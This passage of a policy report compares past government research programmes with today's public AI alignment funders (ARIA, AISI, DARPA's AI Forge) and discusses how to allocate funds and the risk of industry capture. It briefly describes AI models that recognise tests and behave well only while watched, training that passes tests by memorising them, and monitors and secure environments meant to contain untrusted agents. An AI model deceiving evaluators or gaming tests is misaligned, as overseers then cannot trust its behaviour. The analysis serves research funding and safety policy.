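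| Strategic Computing | Advanced in chips, uneven in speech, poor in vision | Several in each field, but the applications needed all their parts | DARPA's managers, who changed often |
| War on Cancer | Poor, with the causes of most cancers unknown | Several, with a heavy early emphasis on viruses | The National Cancer Institute and its advisers, some of whom received its money |
| Operation Warp Speed | Good, with a known target and earlier work on the platforms | Six vaccines on three platforms | Companies and regulators, using trial results |
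| ARPA-E | Varied by project | Many small projects | Programme managers, using milestones |

Warp Speed had the advantage on all three questions, so the table can't show which mattered most. Under Strategic Computing, DARPA funded many approaches and still couldn't build a vehicle whose vision system worked well, which suggests that variety isn't enough when the science is immature. The Fifth Generation project suggests that milestones aren't enough either, because engineers can meet every one and still build a machine that few people want.

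The sceptics are therefore right that governments often choose approaches badly, but the harm depends heavily on how many approaches can fail before the programme does. Japan lost most of its investment when logic programming fell out of favour, whereas the American government could still have met the emergency if four of its six vaccines had failed.

### Which case is alignment most like?

Of the earlier programmes, the War on Cancer most resembles the effort to align models more capable than today's. Researchers disagree about why models behave badly, "alignment" refers to several different problems, and a politician could easily promise a solution that nobody knows how to find. An alignment programme should therefore fund basic research, set no deadline for the final goal, and expect some failed methods to be useful in unplanned ways.

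In some respects alignment is a harder problem than cancer. An alignment funder has no reliable count of models with hidden aims, whereas doctors can count deaths. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Tumours can't do this, although they do evolve to resist drugs. Finally, an alignment method that works on this year's models may fail on their successors, while a cancer treatment that works this year will probably work on similar patients next year.

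In other respects, AI safety research is easier than cancer research. A cancer trial may have to follow patients for years, but researchers can retrain a small model in days, give it a fault on purpose and try again. Officials could therefore find out much sooner that a line of research was failing. Companies also decide when to build and release the next model, so a government can give researchers more time by requiring a company to delay a launch, which it cannot do with a disease.

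Monitors and secure test environments are closer to Warp Speed. Engineers have a fair idea of what to build, and several designs could do the same job, so it makes sense to fund a few at once and compare them. The analogy is weakest at the trial stage, because Pfizer tested its vaccine against the virus that was spreading, while a monitor's testers have to invent the escapes they hope it will catch.

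All these comparisons rely on famous programmes, which are a poor sample because governments advertise their successes. Roland and Shiman point out that DARPA's directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's achievements for Congress, and suggest that DARPA may fail in about 85% of what it attempts. If 15 programmes in 100 succeed and people write books only about those 15, readers will admire the bold managers and close ties to users that they find in every book, even though the other 85 may have had both.

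Critics have the opposite bias. Henrekson and colleagues chose the War on Cancer as one of three "failed or overrated" missions, and they warn against drawing general conclusions from those three. A fairer test would follow every programme that an agency started in a given year. The study of ARPA-E's start-ups comes closest, because it began with companies funded in 2010 and kept counting them after they failed.

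## How today's alignment programmes choose what to fund

Three public programmes on alignment and related problems are too new to judge by their results, but they show how governments now choose among technical approaches. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder that ministers can't dissolve before 2032, built one programme around a single approach. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spread its grants across 60 projects. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation publish a list of problems and invite universities to propose solutions.

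### ARIA's bet on mathematical proof

ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its designer, David Dalrymple, pointed out in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that a test can reveal a fault in a model, but passing it gives little confidence about behaviour that nobody tested. He therefore wanted a mathematical limit on the chance of harm in every situation where people might plausibly use the system.

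His plan relied on what he called a gatekeeper. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI controller to balance its grid. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification, which might require the chance of the controller causing a blackout to stay below one in a million per year. A second AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. Developers train the controller to run the grid well while keeping it simple enough for such a proof to exist. The gatekeeper lets the controller operate only if a small checking program accepts the proof. Otherwise, a more cautious backup takes over.

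Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. An unreliable AI might fail to find a proof, but a correct checker would reject any false proof it produced.

Dalrymple lists several kinds of proof that could work for physical systems, one of which gives every state of the system a danger score. For example, an AI might control the valves of a water tank that overflows at 100 cm, so that each minute the level is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 cm, and shut the system down if the tank runs dry. If the score is the level divided by 100, an overflow scores 1 and the score never rises on average. A theorem in probability then guarantees that the chance of an overflow is no higher than the starting score, so a tank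 that starts at 2 cm has at most a 2% chance of overflowing. The checker only has to confirm that the score can't rise on average from any level, which avoids simulating the tank for years.

The guarantee is only as good as the model. If heavy rain can add 10 cm in a minute and the engineers left rain out of the model, the tank may overflow even though the proof is correct. People can probably list what matters for a water tank. Modelling everything a general-purpose AI agent might do to the people it deals with would be far harder, which is why Dalrymple wanted to start with narrow uses such as power grids and clinical trials.

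He also had a political aim. He hoped that if the £59 million programme worked, rival countries might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In his simplified model of their choices, this could happen if the safer route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. Both thresholds depend on his assumptions.

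### What ARIA changed in 2025 and 2026

Each of the programme's three original parts was supposed to answer a different objection.

| Original part | Objection it was meant to answer | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | Nobody can define safety in the real world precisely enough | Kept it, widened its scope and gave it more money |
| Machine learning, through one £18m award to a non-profit | AI with guarantees could never compete with ordinary AI | Cancelled it |
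| Applications in areas such as energy and clinical trials | Nobody would use such a system | Let existing projects finish, dropped the next round and turned to cyber security |

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues he would probably reject every applicant. Several frontier models in a row had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities the award was meant to fund. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

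This decision applied the principle of additionality. One of ARIA's conditions for any programme is that the result is "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", and Dalrymple decided that the award no longer met it. ARIA had already offered up to five teams funding to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but that cost was small compared with spending £18 million on something AI companies were about to do anyway.

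The second change came a few months later, when ARIA dropped its next round of funding for physical systems such as grids and supply chains. Dalrymple had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of an ordinary chatbot. But according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". That weakened the case for the funding, because a safer way of releasing a powerful model is less useful if anyone can already use the model directly.

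Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In May 2026 she set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million to the tools and judged a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme's aim became helping society withstand attacks and accidents.

The new plan has a good precedent in HACMS, a DARPA programme that used mathematical proofs to protect vehicle software, including a helicopter's. The software held up when expert hackers attacked it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. She knows the method unusually well, but she may also be slower than an outsider to give up on it.

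The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the amount of work it takes. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Proving its 9,300 lines of code correct took about 27 person-years, or roughly one line per person per day. AI may greatly reduce this work. The call cites a large test in which language models wrote programs together with proofs of their correctness. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another.

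ARIA set aside £20 million for this work. It planned to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build software with proven security properties, and to pay one independent team to attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers spend a week trying to break the software, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the attack and choosing a new target. A team that started in September 2026 could complete about eight cycles before funding ends in November 2027. ARIA now reviews applications in quarterly batches, and it had not named the first teams when it last updated its funding notice.

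ARIA does well on Rodrik's test of whether a government can drop failing projects. It cancelled one of its three main parts before spending most of the money, and publicly explained why. But it has never reconsidered the underlying approach, much as the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project never questioned logic programming. ARIA's choice is easier to defend, because its plans changed in response to rapid AI progress and fading hopes of an agreement, and neither is evidence against mathematical proof. It would still help if ARIA said what result would make it stop. For example, it could decide in advance what to do if the attackers keep getting in through gaps in the specifications.

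Even complete success would leave a lot of risk, because ARIA's proofs apply only to attacks that don't involve deceiving people or tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that these attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

The new plan also has less to do with alignment than the old one. Software that has been proven secure may keep a misaligned agent out of a power station, but it won't stop the agent from trying to get in. Ammann's list of open questions includes whether alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, and whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". ARIA's teams depend on AI to write the software and find the proofs, so they need other groups' alignment research to go reasonably well.

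The tools might help with that research. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them for training, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. A program can pass 100 tests by recognising all 100, but a proof has to cover every possible input. The same training would probably make models better at mathematics and programming, so this safety research could speed up progress in capabilities.

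### Sixty smaller bets

AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to (control), and how to design systems that don't try (alignment). AISI's Alignment Project did not commit to a method, so an economist, a mathematician and a software engineer could each propose an answer to either question.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. About one application in 13 won a grant, but nearly 60% of the shortlisted ones did,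 so most of the selection happened at the first stage.

AISI's *How to apply* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and scheduled first-stage results for 17 September. To meet that timetable, assessors would have had to read well over 100 applications a day. A short first stage saves everyone time, but hurried reviewers may favour ideas they already recognise. ARPA-E's managers, by contrast, tended to prefer proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and a quick reading is unlikely to identify those.

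The funded projects vary. One recipient, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people.

The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember. Unlike an employee, an AI agent can be designed to forget a conversation, which may give a company new ways to control the agent's behaviour.

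Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process itself. Developers usually can't predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on during training. This matters when two solutions score equally well but one is honest and the other cheats. Silverstein and a colleague have developed a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether it works at a useful scale and whether researchers can use it to steer training towards the better solution.

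Another grant pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the total awarded in the first round at over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per grant. But the institute had earlier announced that the whole fund was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If both figures are right, the first round used nearly all of the fund.

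AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. By August it had closed applications and said it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This weakens the case for spreading the money so widely. Arrow's advice to start with many lines of research and drop the weaker ones is most useful if the funder later has more money for the projects that do well. If one of the 60 teams finds something important in 2027 and needs £5 million to test it on a large model, the team may have to look elsewhere for the money.

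### A published list of problems

AI Forge, the American programme, starts from a list of problems. DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They published the list in June 2026, after a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They plan to revise it every six months.

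DARPA's *AI Forge* justifies the programme mainly with a market-failure argument. Military and intelligence agencies need AI that is safe to use when lives depend on it, works with old equipment and can pass strict certification. Meeting these needs has no "immediate commercial payoff", so companies neglect them. DARPA also hopes that early public research will make this work less risky for companies, which might then invest in it. Both arguments fit the market-failure case for public funding, though the list of goals looks more like a mission.

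The list has 15 problems, five in each of three areas: interpretability, control, and robustness against deliberate attack. Each comes with a question and an explanation of why current methods fall short, but researchers can choose their own method. One problem is to design evaluations that predict how an AI agent will behave in real use, even though some agents can recognise a test. The problems have no numerical targets, so officials will have to judge whether a project has succeeded. For the evaluation problem, officials could ask teams to predict how often an agent will fail in its first month of use, then score the predictions so that outsiders can check the result.

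To compete in AI Forge, a university sends in a five-page summary of its idea. A council of officials invites some teams to present their plans, then picks the winners, who have 12 months to do the research and demonstrate the result. In the first cycle, each project could cost up to $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing, for which teams apply separately. Winners normally have to release their results under an open licence. This gives AI Forge an advantage over the consortium that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, in which member companies would have kept full commercial rights.

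Each university may submit only one idea per cycle, according to AI Forge, and if it sends several, the council considers only the first valid one it receives. The rule spreads the money across the country and limits the work of reviewing. But it also means the second-best idea at MIT can't compete with the best idea at a university with hardly any AI researchers. Gross and Sampat's study of wartime research is a reason to worry about this, because all the lasting benefit they found came from the places that were already the most inventive.

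Revising the list every six months should help it keep up with AI. But officials may change it once or twice during a 12-month project, so a team could deliver a good answer to a question that is no longer on the list. A one-year project also suits an engineer with a working prototype better than a doctoral student who wants to find out why models misbehave.

In August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first funded projects will therefore produce their final results in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

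| | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The programme director | Applicants, within two broad questions | Officials, after consulting companies and agencies |
| Who chooses the method? | The director chose mathematical proof, and teams choose how to use it | Applicants | Applicants |
| Size of a typical award | £2.5m–£3.5m in the cyber security call | £50,000–£1m | Up to $1.5m in the first cycle, plus computing |
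| When can the funder change direction? | Every eight weeks in the cyber security call | At the next round, if there is one | Every six months, when officials revise the list |

### One large bet or five small ones?

Simple probability helps show when a funder should spread its money. Suppose there are five independent approaches to alignment, and each has a 10% chance of working if it gets a fifth of the budget. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If giving the whole budget to one approach would double its chance of working to 20%, then spreading the money makes success about twice as likely.

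But the approaches may not be independent. They could all assume that a model's behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If this is false, they all fail. In the extreme case where all five succeed or fail together, splitting the money among them gives the same 10% chance of success as any one of them has with its share, while concentrating the money on one gives 20%.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that the five approaches share a single fate, and suppose that they are otherwise independent. The chance that at least one works is

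0.41(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.41 − 0.31q

This equals 0.20 when q is about 0.68. A funder should therefore spread the money if it thinks the chance of a shared fate is below 68%, and concentrate it if the chance is higher.

The answer also depends on how much difference extra money makes to a single approach.

| Chance of success if one approach gets the whole budget | Spread the money if the chance of a shared fate is below |
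|---|---|
| 15% | 84% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 41% or more | Never spread it |

Concentrating funding makes most sense when small projects achieve very little. If a training method must be tested on a large model and one test costs £5 million, five grants of £1 million may buy nothing useful. But a mathematician with a new idea about why models cheat might need two years' salary and a modest amount of computing, and ten times the money wouldn't make the idea ten times as likely to work.

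Counting projects can make a programme look more diverse than it is. If each of 60 independent projects has a 1% chance of a major success, the chance of at least one is 45%. If the 60 projects fall into five groups, and all the projects in a group succeed or fail together, the chance is 5%.

ARIA's theory work shows variety within one approach. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, at universities from Edinburgh to Tallinn and at several smaller organisations. The projects use different branches of mathematics, so one can easily fail while another works. But they all depend on people being able to describe the important parts of the real world in precise mathematical terms. If that proves impractical outside software, most of the projects will be of limited use for making AI safe in the physical world.

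AISI's 60 projects have less in common. An economist's work on incentives and a physicist's work on training are very unlikely to fail for the same technical reason. But no grant exceeds £1 million, and few of the teams can train a frontier-size model. If methods that work on small models usually fail on large ones, many of the projects could disappoint for that same reason, whatever their subject.

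The calculation also assumes that one working approach is enough. AI safety may need several layers, such as a training method that prevents most misbehaviour and a monitor that catches the rest. If at least two of the five independent approaches have to work, the chance of success falls from 41% to 8%. Funding only one approach would then have no chance of success unless somebody else supplied the second layer.

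Funders can start with small grants and then move money to the teams that do best. ARIA's eight-week cycles make this easy within its chosen approach. AI Forge can do it between cycles by revising its list and inviting a successful team to reapply. The Alignment Project has the widest choice of ideas to build on, but it currently has no second round in which to fund them further.

### How far do experts agree?

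The 10% in the example is invented. A real funder would need to get its estimates from somebody, and researchers in the field are the obvious people to ask. The 2025 *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by their importance and by how much progress seemed possible.

All but one of the 53 respondents identified at least one area that was both important and promising. This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence of agreement, because with 105 areas to choose from, those 52 people could each have picked a different one. Tests for dangerous abilities and for deception ranked near the top, as did research into how new abilities emerge as models grow, though one respondent considered that subject risky.

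Ranking methods by experts' average ratings can also place a method low because the experts disagree about it, just as average review scores can. Such a method may still deserve a small first grant, because a year's work could show which side is right.

The survey is a better guide to problems than to solutions. Experts seem to agree fairly well that developers need better tests for deception and better ways to oversee AI agents, and officials can use that agreement to write a list like AI Forge's. The survey is much less useful for judging whether mathematical proofs, new training methods or economic incentives will solve those problems.

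All three funders also assume that some AI systems will misbehave despite their training, so each is paying for some form of containment, using different techniques. AISI asks how to stop AI systems that try to do something dangerous, AI Forge is working on control, and ARIA has a plan for software that attackers can't break. Some overlap is welcome because nobody knows what will work and teams can test one another's results, but the three programmes could easily neglect the same problems.

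In 2026 the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed spending $1.5 billion on a single family of technical approaches. That is nearly 20 times the budget of Safeguarded AI, and would pay for 1,000 AI Forge projects at the first cycle's limit, before computing costs. By the arithmetic above, spending this much on one family is reasonable only if the extra money greatly improves its chances, or if its rivals would probably fail for the same reason. The survey provides no evidence that either condition holds.

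Specialists are also scarce, so much of such a large sum might go on higher pay at first. A government that liked the idea could start with £20 million, as ARIA did in cyber security, pay an independent team to attack the results, and decide on the rest after seeing how many attacks succeed.

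## Can the companies being studied capture the programme?

Public programmes on AI safety depend on the companies they study mainly for money, access to unreleased models, exchanges of staff and advice on which problems to tackle. A company could use any of these to capture a programme, meaning to steer it towards the company's interests.

Capture is harder to show than dependence, most of which governments announce in press releases. Showing capture requires evidence that a programme changed a finding or a priority to suit a company. A favourable report on a model is weak evidence of this, because the model might have earned it.

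### Why small groups often win

The best-known account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. Economists now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler, although he never used it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

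Suppose a lax safety test would earn each of five AI companies £20 million and cost each of 60 million people £5 in extra risk. The companies would gain £100 million and the public would lose £300 million. Each company has good reason to send lawyers to every meeting about the test, but hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save £5. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of Stigler's argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who saw that small groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Stigler added that voters can't hold a ballot on every such question, so they leave most of them to representatives.

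One of his examples was American trucking. In the early 1930s, railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, states tended to set stricter weight limits where railway journeys were short and looser ones where many farmers, another well-organised group, owned trucks.

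Stigler also explained why an industry may prefer a rule to a subsidy. By his estimate, limits on oil imports cost Americans $5 billion a year, while the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it had not had to share the money with new refineries. Similarly, a frontier AI company might gain more from an expensive compulsory test that keeps out start-ups than from a research grant open to everyone.

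ProMarket has also published the objection that Stigler's words "as a rule" claim more than he could support. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's claim, that a rule can protect the public on balance and still favour big companies. For example, large drug companies can afford the required safety trials more easily than small ones.

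A research programme can't ban or license anything, so companies gain less from capturing it than from capturing a regulator. They could still gain, because a reassuring result from a government laboratory helps to sell a model, and a programme that avoids awkward subjects gives ministers less reason to regulate.

### A reactor with friends in Congress

Research programmes can also serve the organisations they pay. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied six American programmes to develop commercial technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a new type of nuclear reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that politicians direct to their own districts to win votes.

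Linda Cohen told Michaud in an interview, *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the satellites had been worth their cost. She considered solar cells a technical success, though they had not yet led to a large industry. She called the other four projects failures because officials continued them after learning that they probably wouldn't work. She did not count a disappointing result as a failure in itself, which is close to Rodrik's view that governments should be judged by whether they stop supporting losers.

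Cohen and Roger Noll had set out the theory earlier, in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983). In their account, once a project begins, politicians have reasons to rush the research and start building, to continue when the likely benefits no longer justify the cost, and to play down the original goal of commercial use. They tested this on the space shuttle and the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee.

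Clinch River was to be a "breeder" reactor, which turns a common form of uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. This seemed valuable in the late 1960s, because officials expected electricity demand to soar and uranium to run short. The Atomic Energy Commission forecast that America would have 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had 103, according to Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*. Cohen says that the forecasts had clearly failed by 1975, but the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years.

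Electricity companies had promised $257 million, more than half of the first estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* dates the cap on their share to 1972, and taxpayers became responsible for almost everything above it. The estimates in the table come from Sokolski, the campaign group LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977), and two publications by Congress's auditors at the GAO, *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) and *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983).

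| Estimate | Total cost | Share covered by $257m | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First projection | $400m | 64% | Sokolski |
| Amount first authorised | $699m | 37% | GAO |
| 1977 | $2.2bn | 12% | LCV |
| December 1982 | $3.6bn | 7% | GAO |
| September 1983, including $1.66bn already spent | $4.2bn | 6% | GAO |

In 1977 the House of Representatives voted 206 to 196 against making industry pay at least half of any cost above $2.5 billion for the Clinch River breeder reactor. LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor (1981)* (1981) records that the House voted 206 to 186 four years later to keep that year's $228 million for the project.

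A wasteful project can keep a majority in Congress if its spending is spread across enough districts. Suppose the government spends $3.6 billion on a reactor, divided evenly across 220 of the 435 House districts. Each of those districts receives about $16 million in contracts, while taxpayers in every district pay about $8 million. A majority of members can then tell their voters that the project benefits the district, even if the reactor is worthless. Cohen says the Clinch River reactor had subcontractors all over the country. Sokolski, who campaigned against the reactor, says most House members had received money for public works in their districts in exchange for their votes.

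Delay also made the project harder to stop. Ending it in 1979 would have cost the government between $152 million and $350 million, according to GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981). Two years later the range was $248 million to $422 million. The rising cost of construction also took money from smaller breeder research projects, which Cohen thinks would have been more useful.

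The coalition broke in 1983, when the Senate voted 56 to 40 to end funding. Sokolski says he had turned the Heritage Foundation against the reactor by pointing out that it was in the home state of Howard Baker, a Republican leader whom the foundation disliked. Other conservatives followed. An executive at Combustion Engineering, which designed ordinary reactors, also secretly helped him, fearing that huge subsidies for breeders would distort the whole industry. Sokolski was a participant and may overstate his role. Budget analysts had also just warned Congress that a last plan to finance the reactor privately would raise its final cost.

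An alignment grant of £500,000 is unlikely to attract defenders like these. A large national laboratory might, especially if it bought services from companies in many districts. The help from Combustion Engineering is more encouraging, because AI companies are rivals too. Google and Anthropic would have the knowledge and the motive to complain if a public programme favoured OpenAI.

### Money and model credits

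OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund, based on figures in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other companies also support the project, so the companies' combined share is larger. The average grant is about £450,000, so losing OpenAI's money would mean about 12 fewer projects out of 60.

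OpenAI had little opportunity to steer the first round. The AI Security Institute ran the selection, and the government announced OpenAI's pledge on the same day as the winners, five months after applications closed. Applicants are unlikely to have written their proposals to please a donor they didn't know about. In a later round they would know, and some might avoid proposing a study that could embarrass OpenAI, even if nobody asked them to. There would be no record of the proposals they decided not to write.

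The institute's own testing is better protected from this kind of pressure because the government pays for it. OpenAI can stop contributing to the grants, but it has no control over the salaries of the people who test its models.

The new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely more heavily on companies. The government will provide £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. At face value, the companies could therefore provide two-thirds of the lab's resources. Channel NewsAsia's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts the whole package that the government announced on 24 October 2026 at about £600 million, which is about three times the value of the companies' contributions.

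Credits create a different kind of dependence from cash, because a laboratory can spend Anthropic's credits only on Anthropic's models. Suppose a laboratory builds a system for spotting new diseases around one company's model, and moving to a rival's would cost £3 million. When the credits run out, the company can raise its price by almost £3 million before the laboratory has reason to leave. Companies that build a factory for a single buyer face the same hold-up problem.

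*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme through which OpenAI will provide its models to developers it trusts. OpenAI has good safety reasons to be selective, since the same biological knowledge can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. But the arrangement also lets a supplier decide who may use its most capable biology tools.

How much this matters depends on what the lab does. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI has no obvious interest in biasing that work, beyond wanting the lab to use its models. The conflict of interest would be much more serious if the lab had to report that an OpenAI model could help someone make a dangerous virus. This could happen, because the lab's remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse. The government could avoid the conflict by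 leaving tests for that danger to the AI Security Institute.

### Access to unreleased models

The British and American testing centres need early access to models even more than they need money. In May 2026 CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

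A hostile inspector would struggle to get that kind of help. But the centre is also industry's main point of contact in the American government, and its agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". If the centre finds a flaw and the company quietly fixes it, everyone is safer, but customers may never learn that the company was about to release a faulty model. The centre's statement gives the number of evaluations but not their results.

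Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside America to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic decided who received the model and could decide differently next time. This access makes the institute more useful to ministers and harder for them to give up.

Suppose the institute expects to test six of a company's models over the next two years, and thinks that publishing a harsh report carries a 25% chance of losing access to all of them. The expected loss from publishing is one and a half tests. An official who cares only about public safety might tone down the report to protect those tests. This can happen without a bribe or a threat from the company, as long as the official believes that access is at risk.

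The institute's published work provides some evidence against capture. The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, so the company can't have delayed them for long. But a finding that a model is very good at hacking advertises the model as well as warning about it, so a report that a company's safeguards don't work is better evidence of independence.

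The institute published test results in May 2024 showing that basic attacks could get around the safeguards of all five models it tested. This was unwelcome news for the developers. However, the institute identified the models by colour instead of name. Names would not have helped customers choose between the five, since all of them failed, but anonymity spared each company embarrassment.

Its more recent finding that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. The finding was also awkward for companies that sell closed models, but they could use it to argue for restrictions on their open rivals.

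There is no known case of a company getting either centre to change a finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because a softened sentence in a draft would be hard to detect from outside. It would be much stronger evidence of independence if the centres published a series of critical reports on named models and the companies that developed those models continued to grant access.

### People who move between companies and government

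Stigler's followers also point to the jobs an industry can give helpful officials after they leave public service, as ProMarket notes. An official who hopes for such a job may be lenient with the industry while still in office.

Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. When the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, he praised its foresight on behalf of Anthropic, which was contributing to the lab (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). His move shows how close the government and Anthropic are, but not that he favoured the company while he was in government.

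People have also moved from the companies to the AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist, and Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming its chief technology officer. The institute needs such people because someone who has trained frontier models knows which shortcuts a company takes and which answers to distrust. But that person may also share the company's assumptions about which risks are serious.

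The hope of a job in industry could make testers stricter if companies hire the people who find the most serious flaws. The danger that it leads to leniency is greater for senior officials who negotiate agreements or choose priorities, because outsiders find it harder to judge the quality of that work.

A waiting period before officials can join a company they have tested would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off good applicants. A year's wait is an expensive condition on a £150,000 job for a researcher who could earn £400,000 at a company. A less restrictive rule would require staff to say when they start discussing a job with a company, and would then take them off that company's tests.

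### Who writes the list of problems?

A company can influence a programme by helping to decide what researchers study, even if it doesn't alter any results. AI Forge's list of problems came from a January 2026 workshop where eight frontier AI companies and government officials reached "consensus" on them, according to DARPA.

Seeking consensus can remove awkward subjects even if nobody is trying to protect the industry. If each of eight companies has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a proposed problem, and one objection is enough to drop it, about 43% of proposals remain (0.9⁸). However, the officials may not have given companies a veto, and they also drew on the government's AI Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote it.

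The list itself shows little sign of capture. One research problem on it is to find out why an AI system failed after a long series of actions, without access to its internal workings, so that operators can assign responsibility. An AI company might well prefer that its customers couldn't do this. Another problem is to build secure test environments on the assumption that the agent inside can't be trusted.

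A third problem, how to secure models that keep learning while in use, looks more convenient for the industry. An attacker could corrupt such models by feeding them false data. DARPA holds that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. They can't use the grant to study whether armed forces should avoid such models altogether. But a military agency has its own reasons for wanting systems that adapt quickly, so DARPA could have reached this position without influence from companies.

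Companies have had far more control elsewhere. At SEMATECH, the chip-makers' consortium, projects were chosen by a board of member companies, with one representative each from the defence research agency and a suppliers' association. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, call this an extreme case of handing public management to the organisations that do the research. They explain that governments did this because officials believed companies were better at choosing technology for commercial products. This reasoning makes sense for a chip, which companies have to sell, but is much less convincing for a test of whether a company's own product is dangerous.

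Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the industry, make a broader version of the agenda argument. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they say that AI companies and some safety organisations have taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and leave the public's representatives to decide which to accept.

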